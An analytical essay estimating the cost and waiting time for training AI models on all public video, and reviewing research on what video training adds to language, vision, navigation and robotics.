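All these figures use the purchase price of hardware and its advertised speed. Renting became much more expensive in 2026, so developers who postponed a run from January had to pay more for it. According to a16z data reported by Asianet Newsable, B200 rents rose 120% between January and the autumn, which means a dollar bought less than half as much time on the same chip. H200 rents rose 160%, and even the six-year-old A100 became more expensive.

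Google may already be several years ahead of developers who buy from Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPU v6e gives nearly six times as much performance per dollar as an H100. If performance per dollar grows 1.31 times a year, an improvement that large takes about six and a half years. Google's advantage is probably smaller in practice, because the comparison uses Google's own procurement cost and leaves out servers and networks, which make up a large part of the total cost. Still, Google has the cheapest computation on this measure, and it also stores YouTube's videos.

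### The wait for each run

The table applies the formula to all six runs with p = 1.31. The first two columns of waiting times start from $20 billion. The last two start from $1 billion, close to the amortised cost that Cottier and colleagues' trend implies for the largest run at the start of 2027.

| Encoding and model | Cost at $2 an hour | $20 billion, no growth | $20 billion, growing 2.4 times a year | $1 billion, no growth | $1 billion, growing 2.4 times a year |
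|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact, fixed-size | $180 million | now | now | now | now |
| Sampled-frame, fixed-size | $2.2 billion | now | now | 3 years | 8 months |
| Pixel-level, fixed-size | $830 billion | 14 years | 3.3 years | 25 years | 5.9 years |
| Compact, compute-optimal | $20 billion | now | now | 11 years | 2.6 years |
| Sampled-frame, compute-optimal | $2.8 trillion | 18 years | 4.3 years | 29 years | 6.9 years |
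| Pixel-level, compute-optimal | $4 × 10¹⁷ | 62 years | 15 years | 73 years | 17 years |

The figures in the bottom row are arithmetic extrapolations rather than realistic forecasts. A budget that started at $20 billion and grew by a factor of 2.4 a year for 15 years would be more than 300 times the output of the United States in 2021. The pixel-level fixed-size run is also doubtful, because money alone would not remove the delays between its training steps.

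These prices cover the use of the chips during the run. A developer that had to buy the whole cluster for the compute-optimal run on sampled frames would need about $22 trillion instead of $2.8 trillion. That would add almost eight years to the wait if the budget stays flat and nearly two years if it grows.

### Which assumptions matter most

The next table varies both growth rates for the $2.8 trillion run, again starting from $20 billion. The 6% row uses the rate from the slow period of 2023 and early 2024, and the 66% row uses the top of Epoch AI's recent range. *Slowdown After 2028* also assumes a gain of 40%.

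| Yearly gain in price-performance | Flat budget | Budget grows 20% a year | Budget grows 60% a year | Budget grows 140% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 85 years | 21 years | 9.4 years | 5.3 years |
| 31% | 18 years | 11 years | 6.7 years | 4.3 years |
| 40% | 15 years | 9.5 years | 6.1 years | 4.1 years |
| 49% | 12 years | 8.5 years | 5.7 years | 3.9 years |
| 66% | 9.8 years | 7.2 years | 5.1 years | 3.6 years |

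The pace of hardware progress hardly matters when budgets grow quickly. Raising it from 31% to 66% a year saves nine months in the last column and more than eight years in the first. Faster budget growth shortens the wait but makes the run more expensive. In the 31% row, the run costs $20 billion when it becomes affordable with a flat budget, about $150 billion if budgets grow 20% a year, and $870 billion in the last column.

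Budgets cannot grow by 140% a year indefinitely, so a more realistic assumption is that they rise quickly and then level off. If they levelled off at $200 billion, the run would become affordable once its price fell to that amount. This would take about 10 years if compute per dollar grew by 31% a year, or 6.6 years at 49%, provided that budgets had reached $200 billion by then.

The uncertainty in the compute estimate is larger than any of this. With a flat budget and a 31% annual gain, each factor of ten in cost adds or removes about eight and a half years. The compute-optimal figures could easily be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, so the 18-year wait could be anywhere from about 1 to 35 years. With fast-growing budgets, the same error moves the date by only four years either way.

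### Video keeps accumulating

The calculation above uses a fixed stock of 10¹³ seconds of video. If the stock grows by 10% a year, the cost of training a fixed-size model on all of it falls by 16% a year (1.10 ÷ 1.31 ≈ 0.84) instead of 24%. The cost of training a compute-optimal model falls by only 8% a year (1.10² ÷ 1.31 ≈ 0.92), because the model has to grow with the data.

The extra video makes a large difference to slow forecasts. With a flat budget of $20 billion, the wait for the sampled-frame compute-optimal run rises from 18 years to 62. At a 49% yearly gain in price-performance, it rises from 12 years to 24. If price-performance improved by less than 21% a year, the run would become more expensive every year. With budgets growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, though, the extra video adds less than a year to the original 4.3.

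The estimate of 62 years is probably too pessimistic, even for a flat budget. The 10% figure comes from a roughly constant rate of uploads, which becomes a smaller percentage of the total as the total grows. If users added 10¹² seconds every year, the wait would be about 28 years. A developer could also stop collecting video at some date and train on what it had.

### Reading every video or reaching a given ability

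The waiting times above are for processing every second of video with a model of a chosen size. Most developers care more about what the finished model can do, and the compute needed for a given ability falls as training methods and data improve, a trend usually called algorithmic efficiency. These improvements do little for a run that must process every token, because if the number of tokens and active parameters stays the same, so does the estimated training compute, 6ND.

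Better tokenizers help with both goals by reducing the number of tokens. In Nvidia's tests, one of its Cosmos tokenizers produced a better picture than a 2021 tokenizer while using a quarter as many tokens, which suggests that the number needed halves about every two years. If that continued, the wait for the pixel-level fixed-size run on a flat $20 billion budget would fall from 14 years to 6. But this is only one comparison, and compression at a given quality cannot improve forever.

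Estimates of gains in algorithmic efficiency agree less than they seem to. The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three. Epoch AI found that the training compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, or falls almost threefold a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), which compiled the prices of running models on benchmarks, estimated about threefold a year.

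The third figure, unlike the first, mostly measures improvement in running models, and training could have improved faster or slower. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for frontier models. They got the threefold figure by looking only at open models, to limit the effect of competition on prices, and dividing out the fall in hardware costs.

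Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 review, cites published estimates of the growth rate for pretraining that range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its best guess for all training is tenfold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, but the author doesn't claim much confidence in it. Outsiders know the training compute of few models, and benchmarks become too easy to be useful for long. One of the author's papers also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at the same time. A critic calculated that correcting this might make the growth rate as much as nine times slower.

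Researchers also disagree about where the gains come from. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, it would have risen about a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. Better data, including text written by other models, probably explains part of the gain. Some improvements may also matter more in larger runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that a modern transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Extrapolating the paper's results to 10²³ FLOP implies a gain of 2.23-fold a year, but none of its experiments used more than about 10¹⁸ FLOP.

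If a developer's budget stayed at $20 billion while hardware improved by 31% a year and algorithms improved threefold a year, it could match the ability of the $2.8 trillion model in 3.6 years, without processing all the video. Across the estimated range of algorithmic gains, from twofold to fiftyfold a year, the wait runs from 5 years to just over one. But if much of the past algorithmic gain came from making training runs larger, progress would slow when budgets stopped growing, and the waits would be longer than these figures. The estimates of algorithmic gains also come almost entirely from text.

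### When waiting beats starting

A developer with a fixed sum to spend on hardware can buy chips now and train for a long time, or wait, buy better chips and train for a shorter time. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out the best choice. If price-performance grows exponentially at rate g, and the developer starts at time S and must finish by time T, the compute per dollar is proportional to

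e^(gS) × (T − S).

As the developer waits, the first factor rises and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative to zero gives T − S = 1/g, so no run should last longer than 1/g. The team used g = 0.281, from a doubling time of 2.46 years, which makes the longest worthwhile run about 3.6 years.

Anything else that improves during the wait shortens the limit:

| What improves over time | Longest worthwhile run |
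|---|---|
| Hardware | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | 1.2 years |
| Hardware and budgets | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, algorithms and budgets | 6.5 months |
| The same, but the developer can add new chips during the run | 10.2 months |

Sevilla and colleagues added the last case in May 2026. If a developer can spend new money on extra chips halfway through a run, it has less reason to wait for a bigger budget. It still has a reason to wait for better algorithms, because the training method may be more or less fixed once the run has begun.

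Epoch AI puts the limit on training time at 8.6 months, with a confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months, based on newer estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold. The training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and would reach the limit around May 2027 if that trend continued. Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so developers would then have to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the same rate.

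The maximum sensible length of a video run depends on its purpose. A developer that wants the most capable model should account for algorithmic progress and keep the run under about nine months. One that only wants to process all the video should consider only hardware progress, which at 31% a year gives a limit of 3.7 years. On OpenAI's Abilene system, the sampled-frame compute-optimal run would take about 150 years. A developer that waited nearly 14 years, bought a new system for the same money and then trained for 3.7 years would finish after about 17 years. The compact compute-optimal run would take about a year at Abilene, so waiting for faster hardware would delay it.

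One reader of *The longest training run* on the forum LessWrong objected that developers routinely save partly trained models and can resume training later with better hardware, or even better methods, so an early start need not be wasted. Another commented that the Human Genome Project started before a rival but had to adopt the rival's faster sequencing method, and both finished a first draft at about the same time.

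A developer that rents chips instead of buying them should wait until just before the deadline and then rent a huge number for a short time, provided that prices fall steadily and the run needs only a small part of the rental market. Neither condition held for large runs in 2026, when rents rose and few chips were available. Sevilla and colleagues did not study renting in detail.

### The 2022 estimate of ten years

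The forum participant who took comfort from the cost of a 10-trillion-parameter compute-optimal model expected it to remain uneconomical for at least ten years, until 2032 or later. Professional analysts at SemiAnalysis had similar doubts. *The AI Brick Wall*, which they wrote before GPT-4 came out, described a very large compute-optimal model that would cost about $30 billion at hourly rates and take more than two years to train on a million A100 chips. It called the plan impractical and put the practical limit between 1 trillion and 10 trillion parameters.

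Training the 10-trillion-parameter model takes about 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 9 billion H100-hours. EconoTimes reported a price of $2.74 an hour for completed rentals in mid-October 2026, which puts the cost at about $25 billion. The forum's 2022 estimate was $47 billion to $88 billion, so the cost has fallen by about 15% to 27% a year, even after the rise in rental prices.

The largest companies can now afford this sum. It equals seven or eight months of Anthropic's current spending on compute, and about 3% of what the big cloud companies were on course to invest in 2026. Another participant's view from 2022 has held up better. They argued that $20 billion was not an absurd price, given cheaper technology, larger budgets and what rich people and governments already spent on doubtful projects.

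Such a run would still be far larger than any known training run. Its amortised cost would be about $15.5 billion, compared with the roughly $1 billion expected for the largest run at the start of 2027. If price-performance keeps improving by 31% a year, the largest training budget would cover this cost in mid-2029 if budgets keep growing 2.4-fold a year, in autumn 2030 if they grow by 60% a year, and in 2037 if they stop growing. The ten-year estimate will prove too long if budgets grow by more than about 26% a year. Hardware is unlikely to be the obstacle, since Meta's Hyperion site could complete the run in three and a half months if it reaches its planned size in 2028.

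The participant also wondered whether a start-up's specialised chip might make the model feasible within five years. Specialised chips became much cheaper per unit of performance, but the ones that stand out in Epoch AI's data are Google's and Amazon's own.

However, a developer with $25 billion may never choose to train this model. If algorithmic efficiency has improved threefold a year since 2022, matching the model's ability now takes about an eightieth of the compute, or 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is less than xAI used for Grok 4. Even if efficiency has improved only 2.23-fold a year, it takes about as much as Grok 4. Developers may therefore have passed the ability that worried people in 2022 without training the model those people had in mind. The respondent who predicted this expected the cost to be a small multiple of GPT-3's, but at $2 an hour, 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $220 million,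 roughly a hundred times what Meta spent on its copy of GPT-3.

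## What a model gains from training on more video

A developer that can afford a video run still has to decide whether it is the best use of the money. The compact compute-optimal run would cost about $30 billion at late-2026 rental prices, and the same sum could pay for a larger text model, more reinforcement learning or more capacity to serve customers. Published experiments use only a small fraction of the world's video, but some compare models trained with and without video.

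### The largest disclosed collections

The largest disclosed collection belongs to Alibaba, which reports training Qwen3.5-Omni, a model for text, pictures and sound, on more than 100 million hours of audio-visual data. If all of that is public video, it is 3.6% of the 10¹³-second stock. Google may have used more for Gemini.

Other developers have used much less. *Emu3.5* (2025), from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, describes a model trained on 63 million videos averaging 6.5 minutes each. Nvidia used about 200 million short clips for Cosmos-Predict2.5 (*World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI*, 2025) and 347.7 million for its successor (*Cosmos 3*, 2026). Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta trained a model on more than a million hours of video (*V-JEPA 2*, 2025). Hwang, Shen and colleagues used clips covering about 155,000 hours (*Mid-Training Language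 Models on Raw Video*, 2026).

| Model | Purpose | Video used (hours) | Tokens | Share of 10¹³ seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Omni | Understanding text, pictures and sound | over 100 million | – | 3.6% |
| Emu3.5 | Generating pictures and text in sequence | 6.8 million | 7.6 trillion | 0.25% |
| Cosmos 3 | Simulating the physical world | 0.5 to 5.8 million | under 20 trillion | 0.02% to 0.2% |
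| Cosmos-Predict2.5 | Simulating the physical world | 0.3 to 3.3 million | – | 0.01% to 0.12% |
| First Cosmos | Simulating the physical world | up to 1.7 million | up to 65 trillion | up to 0.06% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Recognising actions, planning for robots | over 1 million | – | 0.04% |
| Hwang and colleagues' model | Adding vision to a language model | 155,000 | 64 billion | 0.006% |

Some of these figures are estimates. The Cosmos-Predict2.5 clips last 5 to 60 seconds, and the Cosmos 3 row assumes the same range. The Emu3.5 token count assumes that video and its transcripts supplied 55% of the training tokens, as the training recipe specifies.

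Two of the teams used token rates close to that of the sampled-frame encoding. Emu3.5 used an average of 0.27 frames per second of video, with up to 1,024 tokens per frame in the main stage of training, or at most about 280 tokens per second. Hwang and colleagues used one frame every five seconds at about 576 tokens each, or 115 tokens per second.

### Effects on language ability

If video made models better at language, developers could use it to replace the text they are running short of. An early large study of mixed data gave some grounds for hope. Aghajanyan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, ran more than 250 experiments with seven kinds of data, including text, speech, images and code but not video, on models of 8 million to 30 billion parameters. They found that two kinds of data compete for a small model's capacity but can help each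 other in a large one. In simplified form, mixing two kinds of data changes the loss by

−C + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where C is a constant benefit and the other two terms are the cost of competition, which shrinks as the model and the data grow. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that the constant is what produces the "competition barrier", the point at which the benefit starts to outweigh the cost. Whenever C is positive, the equation guarantees that a large enough run will cross that point, so the result is weaker evidence about very large models than it may seem.

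In later experiments, training on video had almost no effect on language performance. Tong and colleagues trained one model from scratch on 520 billion text tokens and another on the same text plus 520 billion tokens of unlabelled video. The second model was slightly better at predicting ordinary web text and slightly worse at predicting a collection of notes unlike its training data. Training on text with image captions gave worse results on both tests than training on text with video, apparently because captions differ so much from ordinary writing.

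The model with video processed twice as many tokens, so it took about twice as much compute to reach nearly the same language ability. A developer with unused text would do better to use that compute to train on the text. A developer that had run out of text could add video without much harm, but could not expect it to improve the model's language much.

*Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* allows a rough estimate of how far images can replace text in training. The researchers trained models of up to 3 billion active parameters on 250 billion text tokens, with up to 75 billion more tokens of images and accompanying text. Average accuracy on 16 text benchmarks hardly changed. According to their fitted curves, adding three image tokens for every ten text tokens reduces the text compute needed to reach the same text loss by 10%, but raises total compute by 17%. Each unit of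 image compute therefore replaced only 0.37 units of text compute. With one image token for every ten text tokens, it replaced 0.5 units. Part of that benefit may have come from the text accompanying the images.

The same models did show one clear improvement in text, on spatial puzzles such as finding a way through a maze. Those trained with images were consistently better at them, even when the puzzles were entirely in words, and the advantage grew with model size. The study used still images, so it isn't clear whether video would help more or less.

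### Effects on vision

The clearest gains are in tasks that involve pictures. Hwang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, to predict the next piece of a video from the pieces before it, without captions or other text. They then gave this model and an unmodified copy the same training on questions about images.

| Benchmarks | Without video | With video |
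|---|---|---|
| Four on video | 49.7 | 52.6 |
| Ten on images | 48.7 | 53.8 |
| Fourteen on text | 48.0 | 48.9 |

The text scores give little evidence that training on video helped. Both models scored below the original language model's 51.4 because training on image questions damaged their mathematics and reasoning. The model trained with video lost less, but the difference could be chance variation. Its advantage on one reasoning test was 5.5 points, while repeated training runs from the same starting point differed by up to 11.7 points.

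The improvement in vision may have little to do with motion. Chart-reading scores rose by 8.2 points, while scores on TempCompass, the benchmark that most directly tests the order and timing of events, rose by only 1.5. The model trained without video had also seen far fewer pictures. Hwang and colleagues note that training on shuffled frames would show whether frame order matters, but they have not done that experiment.

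Nearly all the gain came in the first 30% of training, which used about 47,000 hours of video, or less than 0.002% of the stock. After that, the average image and video scores changed by less than half a point. A larger model might keep improving for longer, and sampling one frame every five seconds leaves out most movement. Emu3.5's loss kept falling on all nine of its test sets during its first 10 trillion tokens of training. But loss can fall without much change in benchmark scores, and Emu3.5 is a much larger model that also trained on text and images.

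Unlabelled video can also make other training data more effective. Tong and colleagues trained one model on 100 billion tokens of questions and answers about images, and others on only 20 billion of those tokens plus 80 billion tokens of video, plain text or captioned images. All the mixed models gave more accurate answers than the specialised one. Plain text helped too, so some of the benefit came from variety rather than from anything special about video.

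Benchmark gains should be read with some caution, because a model can sometimes guess the answer to a question about a video without watching it. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) tested this by giving 17 models only the questions and answer options from three video benchmarks, including Video-MME, which Hwang and colleagues also used. They gave both of their models the same questions, so guessable questions would not automatically favour either model, but such questions make the scores a less direct measure of visual understanding.

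### Navigation and robots

Video helps most when a model has to predict the result of a physical action. In a navigation task used by Tong and colleagues, the model receives four frames from a moving robot's camera and an instruction to move or turn, then predicts the next view. To plan a route, the system predicts the final view for many sequences of moves and chooses the sequence whose final view is closest to the goal.

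The baseline was a model trained on 50 billion tokens of robot navigation data. Doubling that data improved its routes moderately. Adding 50 billion tokens of ordinary video instead improved them more, and also beat adding the same amount of text or captioned images. In a second test, with the total fixed at 200 billion tokens, the results were competitive even when navigation data made up only 1% of the mixture. Robot data is scarce and expensive to collect, so needing much less of it could justify a good deal of spending on video.

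Assran and colleagues applied a similar approach to robot arms. They trained V-JEPA 2's encoder on internet video, froze it, and then used less than 62 hours of robot footage to train a second network, with 300 million parameters, to predict how the scene will change after each movement. The system could then pick up and place objects in two laboratories, although none of the robot footage came from either. The tasks were simple, and the system was given a picture of each desired result. They don't show that more video would lead to a generally capable robot.

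### Reasoning by generating video

Some researchers believe that video generators can learn to reason about pictures the way language models learned to reason in text. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025) tested Google's Veo 3 on tasks it had not been specially trained for, giving it an image and an instruction and asking for an eight-second video of the solution. The system includes a language model that rewrites the instruction, so the researchers checked whether a language model could solve the tasks alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve several key tasks from the image.

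*Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025) was more cautious. Experts wrote test cases for 12 kinds of reasoning, including geometry, physics, rotation and chart reading. Veo 3 showed some potential, but it often failed when the relevant object was small, partly hidden or surrounded by clutter. Both studies tested finished models whose training data outsiders don't know, so they cannot show how much the abilities depend on the quantity of video. The first study also found rapid improvement from Veo 2 to Veo 3, but Google may have changed much more than the data between the two models.

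### LeCun's argument from a child's eyesight

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who led AI research at Meta for many years, makes the best-known case for learning from video. He is also a co-author of the studies by Tong and Assran and their colleagues. The calculation, as Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, records it, runs as follows:

1. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 5.8 × 10⁷ seconds.
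2. The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres, each carrying about 10 bytes a second.
3. The child has therefore taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes.
4. A language model trained on 10¹³ tokens, at about 2 bytes each, has read about 2 × 10¹³ bytes, or roughly a fiftieth as much.

LeCun concludes that text is too scarce and carries too little information for a model to learn how the world works from it. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports a more recent version of the argument with a weaker comparison. In this version, all the text on the internet comes to 10¹⁴ bytes, and a child has seen about the same amount of data.

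The result depends on how one measures information. A 2023 blog post, *On the efficiency of human intelligence*, estimates that the brain receives about 474 kilobits a second from all the senses together, though it calls this estimate "pretty pie in the sky". Over 16,000 hours, that comes to 3.4 × 10¹² bytes, about one three-hundredth of LeCun's original figure and less than the language model's training text.

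Critics also object that most of what people see is repetitive. A commenter in the forum discussion *data and tokens a 30 year old human trains on* argues that the eye discards most visual data before it reaches the optic nerve. LeCun's figure already accounts for this, because it counts only what the nerve carries. The remaining repetition is a bigger problem, because a child looking at the same bedroom wall for the thousandth time probably learns almost nothing new.

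LeCun replies that self-supervised learning needs redundancy, because a model can learn to predict a hidden part of a scene only if the visible parts contain clues to it. This is a good argument for redundancy within a clip, such as a ball following a smooth path from frame to frame, but not for a thousand nearly identical clips of balls, since the model could learn the same pattern from a few of them.

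LeCun's comparison with children also suggests that the quantity of video isn't what limits models. YouTube receives 500 hours of video a minute, so it takes in the 16,000 hours in his comparison in about half an hour. V-JEPA 2 trained on more than 60 times those 16,000 hours, and Emu3.5 on more than 400 times. If a four-year-old understands everyday physics better than these models, the difference must come from something else, such as a better way of learning or the chance to touch and move things. LeCun's argument supports learning from video, but it gives little reason to pay for training on all of it.

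### Whether predicting pixels wastes compute

LeCun thinks much of the work on video uses the wrong method. A video contains many unpredictable details, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree. A model that has to predict every pixel uses computation on these details, and if it can output only one prediction, the result is a blurry average of the possibilities. V-JEPA 2 instead hides part of a clip and predicts an abstract description of the hidden part. A second copy of its encoder produces the description that the prediction is trained to match. This description can record that a ball is moving left without recording the grass behind it.

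The survey *World Models* (2026) reports that an earlier image model of this type learned with much less computation than models that reconstruct hidden pixels. Assran and colleagues describe earlier video generators' results on robots as limited.

However, modern generators such as diffusion models partly avoid the blur, because they can generate one possible future in full instead of averaging them all. Predicting pixels also doesn't prevent a model from understanding a scene. When Tong and colleagues replaced their usual image encoder with raw pixels, the quality of the model's generated images fell much more than its accuracy on questions about pictures. Its text predictions were slightly better than with any of the encoders.

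The pixel-level encoding is hard to justify for a developer that wants only understanding or planning. It uses almost 400 times as many tokens as sampled frames, and the gains in vision and navigation described above came from much coarser data. None of these experiments tested very fine or fast movements, which may need more detail.

### Transcripts as a substitute

A cheaper alternative is to train on transcripts of the speech in videos. Transcripts of all 10¹³ seconds would contain at most 50 trillion tokens. At late-2026 compute rental prices, training a fixed-size model on them would cost about $60 million. Training a compute-optimal model would cost about $1.5 billion, a twentieth of the price of the compact compute-optimal run. The developer would also have to pay for speech recognition, but could reuse the transcripts for every later model.

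Transcripts are probably the better choice for teaching a model facts, explanations and conversation, because they add new text, while the experiments with silent video found almost no improvement in language. Transcripts vary in quality, so Emu3.5 used a language model to score them and kept only the better ones in the second stage of training.

Transcripts are much less useful for learning how things move, because many videos contain no speech and people rarely describe what the viewer can already see. Hwang and colleagues improved their model's vision without using any words, and Tong and colleagues got their best navigation results from unlabelled video.

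Emu3.5 places speech between the video frames that surround it, so the model can connect an instruction such as "fold the edges in" with images of someone doing it. Its developers excluded videos that mainly show a person talking to the camera, where the images add the least. Transcripts would preserve most of the value of such videos. A developer could therefore save compute by using only the speech from lectures and interviews, and including frames only where they show something happening.

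Hwang and colleagues tested another possible substitute, written descriptions of the pictures, and found that it didn't help. They used a larger model to caption frames and trained their own model to predict the caption of the next frame. The image and video scores were about the same as with raw video, but the text score was 1.5 points lower. When the model had to caption the current frame instead, its image scores hardly improved.

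### Duplicates and diminishing returns

Additional video helps less as the collection grows. With the published values of the Chinchilla equation, each tenfold increase in data removes about half of the remaining penalty for limited data. Duplicate footage makes the gains shrink faster, because a near-copy adds tokens but little new to learn.

*VidaForge* (2026), a project on preparing video for training, gives examples of two kinds of duplicate. In the first, four clips from four different source videos show the same rainy street, and the software keeps one. In the second, six distinct clips show similar market scenes, and the software keeps two because an encoder produces almost the same representation for all six. Removing the other four loses some variety, so the right similarity threshold for removing clips depends on how much video the developer can afford to process.

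Filtering for quality and relevance removes even more. Only about 4% of the clips that Nvidia collected for Cosmos-Predict2.5 passed all its filters. The process removed clips that were similar to others, as well as video games, animations and cartoons, which do not follow ordinary physics. For the first Cosmos, at most about 8% of the footage remained. For Cosmos 3, Nvidia kept 347.7 million clips from 3 billion source videos, but these numbers don't give a comparable percentage because one video can produce many clips.

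*Sekai2* (2026), a dataset for models that simulate exploring a place, lists the losses at each stage:

| Stage | Clips remaining | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original clips | 173,303 | 100% |
| After checks on motion and quality | 142,844 | 82% |
| After removing duplicates | 134,880 | 78% |
| After removing clips with too much on-screen text | 88,835 | 51% |
| After checks on camera position and captions | 74,603 | 43% |

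Clips with on-screen text are the largest group removed here, but a developer that wanted a model to learn from lectures would keep them. Clips that one project rejects may be useful to another, so the share worth keeping for a general model is probably higher than 4%, though nobody has measured it.

Careful selection can do more than adding data. Assran and colleagues measured average accuracy on six tests of recognising actions and objects:

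| Change | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| From 2 million to 22 million videos and images | 1.0 |
| From 300 million to 1 billion parameters | 1.5 |
| Almost three times as many training steps | 0.8 |
| Higher resolution and longer clips | 0.7 |

In a separate comparison, the researchers trained one model on a large unfiltered YouTube collection and another on scenes from it that resembled the footage in established datasets. Training on the selected scenes improved the result by 1.4 points, a larger gain than they had got from using eleven times as much data. It also brought the smaller model close to the result for the full dataset of 22 million samples, although larger models gained more from the full dataset. The selection favoured footage similar to some of the test material, so it might help less with unrelated tasks.

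The team also favored selected data in the final training mixture. General YouTube videos make up more than 90% of the mixture's hours, but the team drew only 19% of the training examples from them and 32% from a much smaller set of instructional videos.

If every elevenfold increase in data added another point, training on the whole stock of video, about 1,600 times as much as V-JEPA 2's sources, would add about three points. That is a modest gain for the compute involved, though it is a rough extrapolation from one small model and six tests. Harder tasks could leave more room for improvement, and rare events might appear only in a very large collection.

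### What a selected part of the stock would cost

If only part of the video is worth keeping, the cost of training a model of fixed size is proportional to the share kept, and the cost of a compute-optimal run is proportional to the square of that share. The table uses the late-November price of $2.95 per H100-hour.

| Encoding | Model | All video | Best 10% | Best 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact | Fixed-size | $270 million | $27 million | $2.7 million |
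| Sampled-frame | Fixed-size | $3.2 billion | $320 million | $32 million |
| Pixel-level | Fixed-size | $1.2 trillion | $120 billion | $12 billion |
| Compact | Compute-optimal | $30 billion | $300 million | $3 million |
| Sampled-frame | Compute-optimal | $4.2 trillion | $42 billion | $420 million |
| Pixel-level | Compute-optimal | $6 × 10¹⁷ | $6 × 10¹⁵ | $60 trillion |

Training on only part of the video makes the largest practical difference to the sampled-frame compute-optimal run. With all the video, the run is beyond any company's budget. With 10%, it would cost about as much as Anthropic spends on compute in a year. With 4%, the share that survived Nvidia's filters, it would cost about $6.7 billion. With 1%, it would train a model of 1.3 trillion parameters on 26 trillion tokens and cost less than Grok 4 would have cost at the same prices.

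Finding the best 1% of video is expensive because the developer has to examine all of it. Preparing the whole stock at Nvidia's pace could cost between $440 million and $4.4 billion, more than the compute-optimal training run on sampled frames from the selected video. The developer could reduce that cost by first discarding unsuitable videos by title, length and category, then checking only a few frames from each remaining video.

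Google can choose from most public video, but a company that could collect only 1% of it and kept 4% of that would have about 1.1 million hours, roughly as much as V-JEPA 2 used. Compute-optimal training on that amount in the sampled-frame encoding would cost less than $1 million. Unless the company trained an oversized model or repeated footage, it would run out of good video long before it ran out of money for compute.
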